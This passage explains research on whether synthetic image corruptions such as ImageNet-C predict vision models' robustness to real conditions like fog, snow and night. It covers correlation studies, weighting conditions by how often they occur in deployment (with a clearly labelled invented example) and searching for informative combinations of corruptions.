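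At least two later studies are relevant to this explanation. In *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) considered two corruptions closely related if training on either one helped models handle the other. They sorted 40 corruptions into six groups, putting corruptions together if they had similar relationships to the rest. They then assembled thousands of random benchmarks and compared how much accuracy 21 models lost on each benchmark with how much they lost on real test sets.

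Benchmarks that covered more groups predicted the real losses better. The average correlation with losses on ObjectNet, which shows household objects from unusual angles, was 0.70 for benchmarks with six corruptions from two groups and 0.76 for those with one corruption from each of the six groups. For ImageNet-R, the correlation rose from 0.64 to 0.68. These gains did not require corruptions that looked like the real change, so variety seems to matter as well as resemblance.

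These correlations are much higher than the 0.24 for ImageNetV2, but the figures are not comparable. Laugros and colleagues used the plain fall in accuracy, which tends to be smaller for more accurate models on any test. They state that their models have similar clean accuracy, but these range from ResNet-18 to a far larger ResNeXt-101, so general accuracy could explain part of the correlation.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They used semantic segmentation models, which label every pixel of a picture as road, car, pedestrian and so on. All the models had been trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from Germany and neighbouring countries in ordinary weather. The researchers tested them on Cityscapes pictures with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 3, and on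 ACDC, which contains real street photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and at night.

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation between models' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Visual resemblance to real conditions does not explain these results. Agnihotri and colleagues point out that the synthetic snow looks different from real snow, yet it has the highest correlation. Frost, which overlays a picture of ice crystals, predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did. The result for night is less surprising, because the brightness corruption makes pictures lighter. Synthetic and real snow may still affect the networks in similar ways. A measure such as the minimal sample distance could test this, but the study did not make that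 comparison.

Given the weak result for fog, the researchers go too far in concluding that synthetic corruptions are reliable enough to make photographing real bad conditions unnecessary. They also did not control for accuracy on clean pictures, so the overall correlation of 0.759 may partly reflect newer models being better in all conditions. And a correlation only measures how models compare with each other. If every model lost twice as much accuracy in real snow as in synthetic snow, the correlation could still be perfect, but the synthetic test would badly underestimate how often the models fail.

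One possible remedy is to make the simulation more realistic. *CrowdCC* adjusted its synthetic rain and snow until selected measurements of the pictures fell within the range found in real bad weather. It notes that this checks the pictures' appearance, not whether the models would rank the same way in real weather. *FogDrive* (2026), a simulated driving dataset with three densities of fog, similarly warns users to confirm any result on real measurements before applying it to real fog.

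### Weighting by real frequency

Even if each corruption were a perfect copy of a real condition, the average score could still favour the wrong model. ImageNet-C gives each of its 15 corruptions the same weight, but a deployed system meets conditions at its own rates. Its accuracy in use is

Σ_c w_c · acc_c,

where acc_c is its accuracy in condition c and w_c is the share of cases in which that condition occurs. Clear conditions count as one of the conditions, and the weights add up to 1.

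Suppose that a company can choose between two models for its roadside cameras. Model A is 95% accurate in clear weather and 60% in fog. Model B is 92% accurate in clear weather and 80% in fog. (All of these figures are invented.)

| Share of cases with fog | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.98 × 95 + 0.02 × 60 = 94.3% | 0.98 × 92 + 0.02 × 80 = 91.8% |
| 30% | 0.70 × 95 + 0.30 × 60 = 84.5% | 0.70 × 92 + 0.30 × 80 = 88.4% |

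A is the better choice on a dry inland road, even though B would score 20 points higher on any test that used only foggy pictures. The models are equally accurate when fog makes up 3/23, or about 13%, of cases, so B is better on a coast where fog is more common than that. If mistakes in fog cause worse accidents, the company should give fog more weight, and B becomes the better choice at a lower rate of fog.

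A company can estimate its own rates by checking a random sample of its camera pictures. Without such a check the rates are uncertain, so *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) argues that training for robustness should also preserve clean accuracy. A model with A's accuracy in clear weather and B's accuracy in fog would be at least as accurate as both A and B at any rate of fog.

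Averaging scores with equal weights also counts similar corruptions more than once. Among the 40 corruptions that Laugros and colleagues studied, the average correlation across models was 0.67 for corruptions in the same group and 0.10 for those in different groups. In *CrowdCC*, the models ranked almost identically on lens flare and haze, with a correlation of 0.944. *CrowdCC* keeps both because they arise at different stages of taking a picture and need different remedies. These differences are a good reason to report both results, but a weaker reason to give both full weight in an average.

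### Several corruptions at once

In real use, corruptions often occur together. A car's camera at night may produce a picture that is dark, noisy and blurred by motion, but ImageNet-C applies only one corruption to each picture. Some newer test sets combine corruptions. CCC, which Wang and colleagues describe, applies them in pairs and gradually varies their severity.

Testing every combination of corruptions quickly becomes impractical, because the model has to classify the whole test set again for each one. With six levels for each corruption, including zero, four corruptions give 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations, and the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C would give about 470 billion.

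*TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) uses a limited number of tests to search for the most informative combinations, which are those that greatly lower accuracy but leave the pictures similar to the originals. A combination is worth keeping if no other does at least as well on both counts and better on one. Suppose one combination lowers accuracy by 30 points and leaves a similarity of 0.8. Another that lowers accuracy by 25 points with a similarity of 0.7 adds nothing, but one that lowers it by 40 points with a similarity of 0.6 is worth keeping.

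The search begins with 110 random combinations. It keeps the best, mixes and slightly changes their severities to produce new ones, and repeats this until the budget runs out. To check the method, the researchers also tested all 1,296 combinations of speckle noise, glass blur, brightness and pixelation on a vision transformer with 86.7% clean accuracy. They found 27 combinations worth keeping under a standard measure of structural similarity: nine with one corruption, twelve with two, four with three and two with all four. Testing corruptions separately would have missed 18 of these 27, and 23 of 27 under a different measure of similarity.

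The search saved a modest number of tests. When the researchers ran the same kind of search on questions and computer code as well as pictures, it needed between 35.8% and 89.3% of the full set to find every combination worth keeping. It found these combinations earliest on average in three of eight comparisons with three other search methods, including both comparisons on pictures. The researchers chose the search settings by their results on these same tasks, so the search may do less well on a new one.

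How closely a corrupted picture resembles the original also doesn't show how likely the corruption is in practice. Thick fog changes a picture greatly but is common in some places, while glass blur with a little speckle noise may hardly ever occur. The search can find combinations that a developer would not have thought to test, but the developer still has to find out how often they occur.
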